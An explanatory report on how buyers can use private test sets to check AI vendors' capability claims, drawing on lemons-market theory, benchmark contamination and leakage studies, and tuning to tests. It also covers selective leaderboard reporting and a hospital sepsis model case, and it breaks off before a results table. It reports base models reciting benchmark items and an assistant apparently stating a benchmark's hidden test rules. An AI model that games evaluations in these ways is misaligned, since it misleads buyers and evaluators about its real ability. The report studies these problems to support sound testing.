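# Private Test Sets Held by Buyers as a Check on AI Vendors' Capability Claims

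## What a buyer's private test set is and why secrecy should help

A private test set is a collection of test items and correct answers that a buyer uses to score the AI systems it is considering, and keeps secret from vendors and the public. The buyer is the organisation that pays for a system and bears the consequences if it works badly. The vendor is the company that sells the system, either the developer of the underlying model or a company that has built a product on another firm's model. A buyer without its own test has to rely on the vendor's test results and on public benchmarks, whose questions, and usually answers, anyone can read. In both cases the vendor, which gains most from a high score, either ran the test or could study it beforehand.

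### From the brochure to the contract

Suppose a benefits agency wants software to sort incoming claims letters, so that new applications go to one team and appeals, which carry a legal deadline, go to another. One bidder promises "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) quotes this wording from a form that an AI vendor filled in for American local governments. The agency's panel enters 90 beside the other bidders' figures, each of which comes from a different set of letters. The lawyers drafting the contract can then either leave the figure out and guarantee only uptime and support hours, or copy it in as a service level without knowing which letters it refers to.

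Suppose the agency receives 10,000 letters a week. At 90% accuracy, 1,000 of them would go to the wrong desk. If accuracy on this agency's letters, with their handwriting and crooked scans, is actually 78%, 2,200 would go to the wrong desk. The vendor could still truthfully say that its internal testing showed 90% accuracy.

To create a private test set, the agency would set aside a sample of old letters before inviting bids and have experienced staff record the right desk for each. It would also fix an acceptance threshold, the score below which it would not buy or keep a product. Every bidder's product would then sort the same letters over the serving route the agency would use afterwards (the host, model version, settings, system prompt and added tools through which the model reaches the buyer). However, as *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach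 and Lindell, 2018) points out, a contract cannot spell out a test that has to stay hidden. The agency can state the threshold and describe what the test measures, but the vendor has to take the letters themselves on trust.

### Public, partly private, private and sequestered tests

*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) distinguishes a test's content from its design. The content is the items, answers and scoring rules, while the design is what the test measures and the evidence that its scores support that interpretation. A tester can hide the content and publish the design, and there are good reasons to do so, discussed later with how the test is run.

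Existing tests differ widely in how much of their content vendors can see. Stanford publishes nearly all the prompts, model outputs and scoring scripts for its HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) benchmark. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, gives entrants feedback on public data while they work but uses a hidden set for the final ranking. Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, runs leaderboards called SEAL on items it does not release. For face recognition, vendors submit their algorithms to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs them on images that no vendor receives.

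Few buyers can do what NIST does, because many commercial models run only on servers the buyer does not control. To test such a model, the agency must send out each letter in full, and whoever runs the server could keep a copy. The agency's test set is therefore private but not sequestered. Truong and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, the American college admission test, whose candidates remember little of the test afterward. Leakage means any route by which private test content, or information about it, reaches a vendor. Scores can also leak information through adaptive reuse, meaning repeated testing on the same items in which earlier scores influence what the vendor submits next.

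Hiding a test from the public also does not make it independent of vendors. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) gives the example of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark that OpenAI used to advertise its o3 model at the end of 2024. OpenAI had funded the benchmark, had agreed with its maker, Epoch AI, not to disclose the partnership until o3 came out, and had promised only verbally not to train on the items. Scale AI has a milder version of the problem, since it supplies training data to some of the companies whose models it ranks. A buyer that draws a test from its own files has more reason to want an accurate score, because it loses money if the score is wrong.

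A private test should avoid or delay three problems with public benchmarks. The first is contamination, where test items or close copies of them appear in a model's training data. The second is tuning to the test, which means raising a score by adapting to a known test's format or subject without an equal gain in the underlying ability. The third is saturation, where the best systems all score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. The next section covers how large these effects are.

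### Why good products cannot prove themselves

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives economists' standard account of markets in which sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers do not. In its used-car example, good cars and bad ones ("lemons") sell for the same price because buyers cannot tell them apart. That price reflects average quality, so owners of better cars keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale and then their price.

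In Akerlof's worked example, which is an extreme case, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each owner values a car at its quality, and each potential buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But at any price p up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore p/2, which a buyer values at 3/2 × p/2, or three quarters of p. That is less than the price, so no car is sold.

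Unlike car owners, AI vendors decide how good to make their product, a case Akerlof also covers. When buyers judge by a statistic for the whole market, the returns to quality go mainly to sellers as a group, and very little goes to the seller who paid for it. In the agency's column of figures, a vendor whose product would sort 90% of the agency's letters correctly looks the same as one whose product scored 90% on tidy letters the vendor chose. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licensing as the usual remedies. A guarantee of accuracy would protect the agency only as well as the test specified in its contract.

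Honest vendors can seldom solve this problem by publishing their results. In theory, the best vendor discloses, then the second best does so to avoid being taken for worse, and so on until only vendors with bad products stay silent. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews why this process is rarely completed. It requires disclosure to be free and verifiable, and in practice sellers choose favourable figures or bury the others in complexity.

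In one experiment, some 330 people recruited online judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews, 30 cases each, and could hand any case to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, or "lemons", 15%, but a third of the lemons still carried a high accuracy score. Some groups saw these scores, and how reliably a high score identified a good system depended on the number of lemons. Seven of the eight high scorers were good when the pool had three lemons, but only one of four was when it had nine.

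Seeing the scores helped people avoid bad systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad ones, but it helped less when most systems were bad. A published accuracy figure is less useful the more bad products can display it, so the agency needs a figure that is hard for bad products to obtain. Even that may not be enough, because participants in another group, who could see exactly which systems were good, still handed over only about 58% of cases and lost around a fifth of what they could have earned. These were online workers playing for very small sums, so the percentages will not carry over to procurement, but they do suggest fixing the acceptance threshold before the scores arrive.

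### What vendors disclose when governments ask

In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) at IBM proposed a standard disclosure document for AI with the lemons problem in mind. They modelled it on the declarations of conformity that suppliers issue in other industries, and thought it could form the basis of service level agreements. They also argued that the choice of metrics and test conditions should not be left to the supplier, who may pick those that make the product look good.

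The version now in wide use in American local government drops that condition. The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local agencies formed in 2023, asks vendors 23 open-ended questions. Kuehnert and colleagues collected the 39 sheets that vendors had submitted as of October 2025, some public and some with restricted access. Two of the researchers independently rated the answers as minimal, partial or substantive disclosure, using a rubric by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit. They matched each heading of the rubric to the questions most likely to elicit the relevant facts, and settled disagreements by discussion.

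Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 earning the top mark. On evaluation and testing, 22 received the lowest mark. Twenty-one sheets gave no performance results, and 18 of those named or alluded to a metric without giving a number. Other vendors gave overall scores on data they described only as "internal" or "proprietary", and none reported a result on a publicly available dataset. Some answered the question about performance with a selling point, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time.

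In interviews with 19 people from vendors and public agencies, vendors said they were cautious because anything they write to a government may become public under records laws and reach a competitor. Many also build on another company's model and do not know how that company trained it. These reasons explain silence about methods and training data better than silence about results, since a firm can measure how well its product sorts letters without knowing how the underlying model was trained.

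The vendors in the study had all chosen to join a disclosure scheme, so the rest of the market may disclose less. But a vendor that leaves a blank on a form anyone might read may still have the figures, and some vendors may share them in a closed bid. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the sheets are useful for starting a conversation but should not be the basis of a technical evaluation, for which they suggest audits, pilots and system testing.

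### Why hiding the items should help

A software buyer has one advantage over Akerlof's car buyer because it can try the product first. Buchsbaum and colleagues argue that in such markets the information is available but costly to get. No one can check every input, so the buyer checks a few, and a seller who knows which ones can prepare for them. Their example is Volkswagen, whose diesel engines ran cleaner in the official emissions test than on the road. They also cite reports that the emission controls on a Fiat diesel switched off after 22 minutes, while the German test lasted 20 minutes.

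They show in a short, general lemma that for any finite list of test inputs, there is a product that answers every input on the list correctly and every other input wrongly. Such a product stores the right answers for the list and returns a wrong answer to everything else. This is only the worst case, and nobody sells software that bad, but it shows which assumption the ordinary statistics of testing depend on. A score on a random sample of letters is a fair estimate of performance on all the letters only if the vendor built the product without knowledge of the sample. The buyer makes that assumption true by keeping the sample secret.

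Secrecy should also change what vendors find worth doing. A vendor with a month of engineering time might choose between improving its product, which adds one point of accuracy on everybody's letters and so on any fair test of letter sorting, and training on the items of a published benchmark, which adds five points there and nothing anywhere else. Training on the benchmark is the better choice if buyers go by the published score, but it gains the vendor nothing if the agency's hidden letters decide the sale, whereas improving the product still adds a point. A vendor that knows the test consists of claims letters can still game it to some extent by practising on claims letters from elsewhere, but that is hard to distinguish from getting better at the job.

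Developers do reason about benchmarks in this way. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of English-French language models, treats contamination as a game in which each developer chooses, directly or indirectly, how much benchmark material to include in its training data. It argues that developers' intentions matter less than whether contamination is rewarded by how the community values scores. The team therefore decided not to remove benchmark items from its own training data.

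Two older models from outside AI evaluation make the incentive argument more exact, but both rest on assumptions a buyer should know about. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) models an evaluator who publishes a rule for accepting candidates, who can then pay to change how they look. In one example, candidates have scores from 1 to 100, those at 50 or above are qualified, and each extra point costs a third of what acceptance is worth. With a cut-off at 50, unqualified candidates at 48 and 49 find it worth paying to reach it. Raising the cut-off to 52 keeps them out, but qualified candidates at 50 and 51 then have to pay to get in. If the chance of acceptance instead rises gradually, by no more than a third per point, no candidate gains by paying for extra points. Braverman and Garg prove that, under mild conditions on costs, the most efficient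 random rule always leaves candidates with no reason to manipulate.

The model assumes a single measurable feature, manipulation that leaves true quality unchanged, and an evaluator who announces the odds and sticks to them. It describes a public lottery, and Braverman and Garg dismiss plain secrecy as impractical because information leaks over time. Truong and colleagues extend the idea to AI tests, observing that a hidden and changing set of items makes the score random from the vendor's point of view. The analogy is loose for a buyer with a fixed set of letters, because the same product will get much the same score each time. That buyer's situation is closer to another of Braverman and Garg's results, that noise in what the evaluator observes can improve accuracy even under a fixed cut-off.

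*Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) is closer to the buyer's situation. It traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who wanted the content of civil service examinations kept uncertain so that candidates would find aptitude "of equal necessity in relation to every part". In the paper's model, an agent works on two tasks, and only the agent knows which is easier. The employer wants balanced effort. If the agent knows the pay formula, it puts too much effort into the easier task. If the employer commits to choosing at random between two formulas, one favouring each task, a cautious agent hedges by working on both. For the benefits agency, the tasks might be reading typed letters and reading handwritten ones, where only the vendor knows which are easier to get right.

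Some transparent scheme works better than an opaque one when the agent has no private knowledge of costs, when the agent is not risk-averse enough, or when the employer has too little need for balance. Opacity also puts more risk on the agent, who has to be paid for bearing it. The condition on risk aversion is a real obstacle to applying this result to AI vendors, since a vendor with thousands of customers probably does not worry much about losing one agency's contract, though a small firm might. Gaming in this model means putting too much honest effort into one part of the work. The model therefore supports a hidden test that covers the whole range of the work, but is less relevant to faked ability.

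Some theory suggests, however, that hiding a rule can make an evaluator's decisions less accurate, particularly when the evaluator does not know what the people being evaluated think the rule is. Truong and colleagues summarise work by Ganesh Ghalme and others that calls this loss the "price of opacity". A vendor that guesses wrongly what the agency cares about may spend its month improving the wrong thing.

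### Detection and deterrence

A private test set can do two separate jobs. It can show a buyer how well a product does on the buyer's own work (detection), and it can lead vendors who expect such tests to change how they build (deterrence). Detection requires only that the test items stay hidden and resemble the buyer's work. It works even if the vendor isn't cautious or doesn't know the test exists, and even if no other buyer takes part.

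Hidden tests deter gaming more when more of a vendor's income depends on them. In the example of the engineering month, gaming gains the vendor five points with customers who rely on the public benchmark and none with those who test privately, while real improvement gains one point with everyone. If all customers are worth the same, gaming remains the better plan until private testers make up 80% of sales. These numbers are invented, but with any similar ones, a single agency's share of sales is far too small to change the vendor's choice. Braverman and Garg describe a related problem in markets with many evaluators, such as college admissions, where each evaluator affects the overall outcome so little that it has little reason to follow a rule for the common good.

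When testing has changed sellers' behaviour, many customers could usually see the results. Erlei and colleagues review research which found that when hygiene grades became prominent, restaurants improved their practices and diners moved towards places with better grades. A score kept in one agency's procurement file doesn't put this pressure on vendors. But the agency can still use it to learn, before buying, that a product claimed to score 90% scores 78%. It can then buy a better sorter, whose vendor might have lost the contract if the agency had relied on brochures alone.

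## How far scores on public benchmarks can be trusted

Public scores are free, so a private test is worth paying for only if public scores mislead buyers enough to change what they buy. Contamination, tuning to the test and selective reporting all raise a product's published score above what it would get on new test items. Saturation leaves scores accurate but too close together to distinguish the best products. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 publications on the weaknesses of AI benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later, and found complaints about contamination, gaming and the failure to separate signal from noise. These complaints don't establish how many points a buyer should subtract from a score, and the measured effects of such problems vary widely between models.

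### Contamination

Developers train language models on web text, which includes many benchmark questions, often with their answers, in code repositories, lecture notes and blog posts. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched for 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For 13.8% of the questions, the top five search results contained the right answer and much of the question's wording. A model trained on such pages may recall an answer instead of working it out.

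A question's presence on the web does not prove that a model learned it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides more direct evidence from base models, which have been trained on bulk text but not yet trained to act as assistants. Testers usually show a base model a few solved examples and then a question. After answering, the model tends to keep writing, often adding more questions in the same format, until a stopping rule cuts it off. The researchers switched off the stopping rules for four public base models on 20 benchmarks and compared what the models wrote with the rest of each test set. They counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer, none of which were in its input. They ignored differences in capitals and spacing but accepted no paraphrases.

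Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including the reference solutions. It also reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA (elementary science), 80.1% of GSM8K (school mathematics) and 34.6% of GPQA-Main (graduate-level science). In one run it solved a HumanEval problem and continued with the next four in order, reproducing the original's misspelling of "example". Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval but much less of the other benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval, and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base reproduced 6.7%. No model reproduced a complete item from HellaSwag, PIQA or MATH-500, so by this measure those benchmarks did not leak.

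The researchers then rescored each model, marking every leaked item wrong.

| Base model | Average over 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

Rescoring drops ERNIE from first place to last. The lower score probably understates its ability, because it could probably have solved some of the leaked items unaided. On HumanEval, for example, rescoring cuts its score from 100% to under 4%, which is too low to reflect its programming ability. But the strict matching rule also misses items that a model remembers but cannot recite in full. ERNIE's loss of 16.6 points is therefore only a rough guide to how much its original score was inflated. The contrast between models is more informative, since two of the four lost less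 than two points.

Buyers seldom use base models directly, but vendors build assistants on them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also found signs of leaks in a finished assistant, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark whose hidden tests check work done in a computer terminal. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without mentioning vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. Textbooks print standard choir ranges, so this case alone is weak evidence. But across 63 tasks solved in the normal way, an automatic judge counted nine where the model stated apparent hidden rules, compared with only one for its predecessor.

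Neither result shows how much a given amount of exposure adds to a score. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* by training small models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Up to ten copies made almost no difference, but at about 100 copies the scores jumped to near the maximum. When they reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the scores fell back to almost zero, because the models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect of the copies.

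The ten-copy result does not establish a safe limit for buyers. The largest of these models had 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) tested larger models, with 7 and 31 billion parameters, and gave them much less to memorize. Each of its 2,048 small database and programming tasks has a missing piece with four plausible values. Nothing in the task reveals which value is right, so a model that was not trained on the answer has a 25% chance of getting it right. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared them on the same tasks. Training on the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. The gain was almost as large when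 Singh reworded the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points), and part of it remained when they were restructured (2.8 to 5.6 points).

These figures cannot be used to correct scores on real benchmarks, where a model can often work out answers it has not seen. They are, however, evidence against making a private test by paraphrasing a public one. Rewording stopped memorised solutions from working in the MATH experiment but had almost no effect in LeakScale, probably because a full solution is long and easily disrupted, while a single value is easy to reuse. Rewording may therefore do little for a test that asks which desk should receive a claims letter, since that answer is also very short.

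### Tuning to the test

A developer can tune a model to a benchmark without training it on any of the test items. The developer can generate practice material that resembles the benchmark, train the model on the expected answer format, or work out what the grader rewards. The tuning becomes visible when a slight change to the test lowers the model's score.

Lo and Lo (2026) built MaxxBench from 89 tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. They changed a requirement or the starting code in each task, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the tests to match. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Drops of 13 and 16 points are large for such small changes. Some of the loss could still come from the altered tasks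 being harder. Comparing how human programmers do on both versions would help settle this.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how training on data from Chatbot Arena affects a model's scores. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Developers whose models appear there can collect the prompts. The researchers trained the same model several times with a fixed amount of data, varying only the share from the Arena. As that share rose from none to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts in the Arena's style, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena data had little benefit on other tasks.

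LMArena, which runs the site, replied that the result does not carry over to the Arena because ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. That is a fair point about the Arena, but most public benchmarks are fixed sets with automatic grading, as ArenaHard is. If the training data contained close copies of ArenaHard's prompts, part of the gain came from contamination.

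A lower score on altered questions seldom shows which of the two faults caused it, and neither may be the cause. Reddy M and Karmakar rewrote 100 MMLU questions to describe key names and terms indirectly, and the accuracy of six older models fell by 7.0 points on average. But GPT-4o, one of the six models tested, wrote the new versions and may have made some of them harder or less clear. With about 17 questions per subject, a few bad ones would matter. On plainly paraphrased questions, GPT-4o's score rose by 9 points.

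### Selective reporting

A vendor can also raise its published score without changing its product, by testing it several times and publishing the best result. Scores vary by chance, so the highest of several tends to exceed the product's true average. Similarly, the vendor can publish results only from the benchmarks on which its product did well.

Singh, Nan and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let developers test unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they released. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. To measure how much this could help a developer, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. On the Arena's scale, a 17-point lead means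 winning about 52 of every 100 votes, so a trivial difference in win rate was enough to change a model's rank. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap. They do, but a developer who can pick the higher of two such scores benefits from this chance variation. LMArena also estimated the gain at only about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes come in after release. Simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggested much larger gains, but LMArena pointed out that these depend on how far apart the researchers assumed the versions to be. LMArena added that any developer may test several versions, and promised that when a developer has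 tested more than ten at once, it will label the scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrive. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Even if LMArena is right about the size of the inflation, its argument holds only where testing continues after publication. A fixed benchmark collects no new votes that could lower an inflated score quoted in a sales brochure.

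Choosing the best of several genuinely different versions is less of a problem for a buyer if the buyer gets the version that earned the score. But Singh, Nan and colleagues note that nothing guarantees developers offer customers the version on the leaderboard. The winning settings may also be too expensive to use. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. The benefits agency would be buying a much cheaper setup.

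### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score near the maximum and the gaps between them are smaller than the margin of error on a gap. For example, if product A gets 485 of 500 items right (97%) and product B gets 480 (96%), A leads by 1 point. The standard error of a score p on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 0.76 points for A and 0.88 for B. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 1.16 points, and the 95% margin is about twice that, 2.3 points. A's lead is therefore 1 point, give or take 2.3, so B could easily be the better product. Five mistakes in the answer key could also produce this five-item gap. Comparing the products item by item narrows the margin somewhat, as a later section explains.

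Benchmarks can quickly become too easy to distinguish between models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the score that the best models of a given size could reach at different times. For fairly small models, with 13 billion parameters, the estimate for a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 3% at the start of the paper's data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to only 52%. A buyer comparing a small, cheap model with a large one would see little difference on the mathematics test but a substantial one on MMLU-Pro.

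A test can sometimes separate the leading models again by setting a higher standard. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) did this with 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers put each prompt to each model six times and calculated two scores. The first is the share of individual answers that were right. The second is the chance that a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, 16 answers in total. The table shows the five highest-ranked of 18 models.

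| Model | Single answer right | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% (±1.5) | 92.4% (±4.3) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% (±1.5) | 86.9% (±5.2) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% (±1.5) | 85.8% (±5.8) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% (±1.6) | 83.4% (±5.8) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% (±1.7) | 80.5% (±6.4) |

On a single try, the five models score between 96% and 98%, and the margins of error are too wide to rank most of them. When all 16 answers have to be right, the average score falls to 86% and the top model is 12 points ahead of the fifth. The margins of error are also wider, so the second and third models still can't be ranked against each other.

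The size of the fall depends on how a model's errors are spread. GPT-6.2 Astra is right 97.8% of the time. If its errors were random, it would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time. The actual figure was 92.4% because most of its errors were on the same few prompts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model always got wrong and half from prompts that it got wrong only on some tries.

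Which figure matters depends on the buyer's work. An agency that sorts each letter once needs the single-try figure, measured on its own letters. Consistency matters more when one case passes through many automated steps, or when two claimants who send nearly identical letters should get the same treatment. Neither column predicts performance on office work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts on which at least one of their trial models had failed. They also keep about 80% of the benchmark's prompts private to discourage overfitting.

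### Evidence that public scores hold up

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), the best-known attempt to measure inflation in benchmark scores, found less of it than many people expected. The study tested dozens of models on the public GSM8K benchmark and on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems commissioned to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. The worst-affected models scored 8% lower on the new problems, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them. But the leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did about equally well on both sets.

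Leading developers may have kept the test out of their training data more carefully, or their models may have been good enough at arithmetic that having seen the answers made no difference. The researchers lean towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and a company is unlikely to clean the data for just one of its models. If they are right, contamination matters most on tests that are hard for the model. They also found that a model with an inflated score could still be capable. Phi-2, a small model with a 6% drop, solved more than half of the new problems.

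These results date from 2024, but the problem persisted in the base models that recited their benchmarks two years later. Some recent checks are reassuring, though. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, searched the training data of their own small model for overlap with its benchmarks and removed the affected items from the tests. Most scores moved by no more than 2.5 points, and a few rose slightly. However, they were checking their own product, and such a search cannot correct for overlaps it misses.

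Zhang, Jin and colleagues looked for inflated scores using AIME 2025, a mathematics competition whose problems became public in February 2025. If later models had trained on the problems, they should do better on AIME than their scores on an older mathematics benchmark predict. Across 90 models, scores shifted slightly in that direction, but the shift could well have been chance (p = 0.15). The method cannot rule out modest inflation, and it would miss inflation that affects both benchmarks equally.

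Models often keep their rank even when their scores fall. Kimi K3.1 Pro led DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by 8 points on the original software tasks and by 5.5 on the altered ones. Drops of the size seen on GSM1k could not have reversed a 20-point gap. But ERNIE's 5-point lead over the next base model disappeared when the leaked items were removed.

Public scores are therefore good enough for drawing up a shortlist, especially where one product leads by 20 points or more on several benchmarks. They are a poor basis for choosing between products a few points apart. The agency also cannot use them to determine whether a product will meet its acceptance threshold, and they do not directly measure performance on claims letters.

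### What a drop from a public to a private score may contain

Suppose that a letter-sorting product scores 94% on a public benchmark of business documents and 78% on the agency's private test set. Cheating by the vendor is only one possible cause of the 16-point gap, and two intermediate tests would partly separate the possible causes. The figures in this table are invented.

| Test | Score | Drop | What the drop may contain |
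|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark, as published | 94% | | |
| Same benchmark, run by the agency over its own serving route | 91% | 3 | Weaker prompting or settings; selective reporting |
| New items written to match the benchmark | 87% | 4 | Contamination; tuning to the test |
| The agency's own letters | 78% | 9 | Harder items; a different task |

Prompting and settings can change a score by more than 3 points. When Kelly and colleagues reduced GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning effort from its highest level to a low one, the model's single-try score fell from 97.8% to 94.9%, and its chance of getting all 16 answers right fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. A vendor normally publishes the score from the settings that suit its product best, while the agency may write a hurried prompt and choose the cheaper mode.

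Faulty grading can have the same effect. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a popular program for grading mathematics answers gave the benchmark's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%, and they helped correct the program. Zhang, Da and colleagues had to raise a default limit on answer length because it cut some models off mid-reasoning.

Few buyers will write new items to match a public benchmark, because doing it well takes a lot of work. The GSM1k team started with 2,108 problems. A second person solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded every problem where the two answers differed. The team also matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to the original. It then checked that the two sets were equally hard, since otherwise a lower score on the new problems might only mean that they were harder. People given 15 minutes solved an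 average of 4.07 of the old problems and 4.36 of the new ones. Others, asked to find the one new problem among four old ones, succeeded 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Two models that predate the public benchmark, and so could not have trained on it, did about equally well on both sets.

The agency's own letters are probably harder than the benchmark documents, since they include handwriting and crooked scans, and some contain both an appeal and a new application. The benchmark may also test a different task, such as telling invoices from contracts rather than deciding which of two desks should receive a letter. As an inexpensive check, experienced staff could sort samples of both. If they also do much worse on the letters, difficulty explains at least part of the drop.

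Comparing products also helps, because contamination affects models unequally, as the four base models' losses of 1.3 to 16.6 points show. If every product scores about 15 points lower on the agency's letters than on the public benchmark, the letters or the agency's set-up are a more likely cause than contamination. A product that loses 30 points while its rivals lose 15 deserves a closer look, but the cause may be poor handwriting recognition.

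The drop alone therefore does not prove cheating. Word-for-word recitation of test items, including their typing errors, is much stronger evidence of contamination. Even that does not show intent, since a developer can pick up a copied benchmark by accident when collecting text from the web. The agency does not have to settle the question before it buys. It can recover any points lost through its own prompt or settings by improving them and rerunning the test, and it can look for a product that does better on its letters to make up the remaining loss.

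## What tests on unseen data have found

The example of the agency, with its fall from 94% to 78%, was invented. Published cases of someone checking a vendor's claim on data the vendor had not seen are scarce, because buyers that run such tests have little reason to publish them. The best-documented case comes from American hospitals, where a vendor's first product scored well below its advertised figure and its second scored about as well as claimed.

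### A sepsis warning at Michigan Medicine

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Epic's fact sheet listed the model's accuracy as 76% to 83%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. These figures refer to the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing would have an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1.

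In 2021 researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published a test of the sepsis model on nearly 40,000 of the health system's hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They left out scores that the model produced after a clinician had already stepped in. The AUROC was 0.63, which several news reports wrongly described as 63% of patients classified correctly. At the alert level the researchers examined, the model caught a third of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were right. MedCity News (2021) reported that the model raised alerts on nearly a fifth of all patients but picked up only 7% of the sepsis cases that clinicians had missed.

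Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" and attributed the difference in results to how each side defined the onset of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be useful to a hospital or its patients.

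Later results fit that explanation. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a test elsewhere that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes and got an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. It also cites one in which the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the testers counted only predictions made before treatment began. The model used antibiotics as an input, so some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis probably came from data on treatment that doctors had already started.

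Epic may therefore have honestly reported a figure that measured something other than what hospitals wanted to know. A letter-sorting vendor could do the same by counting a letter as an appeal only if it contains the word "appeal". The benefits agency would discover this only if its own staff had decided which letters were appeals.

### The second version, where the vendor's figure held

Epic released a new version in 2022, a different kind of model that each hospital can train further on its own past records. It addressed some of the criticisms of the first version, but that does not prove that the Michigan study caused the redesign.

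The lead researcher at Michigan then tested the new version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) used records of 227,091 patient visits to four health systems, collected after each had switched to the new version. Epic had told the researchers in a video meeting that its own tests gave an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.86. The table shows the results when they set the alert level at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

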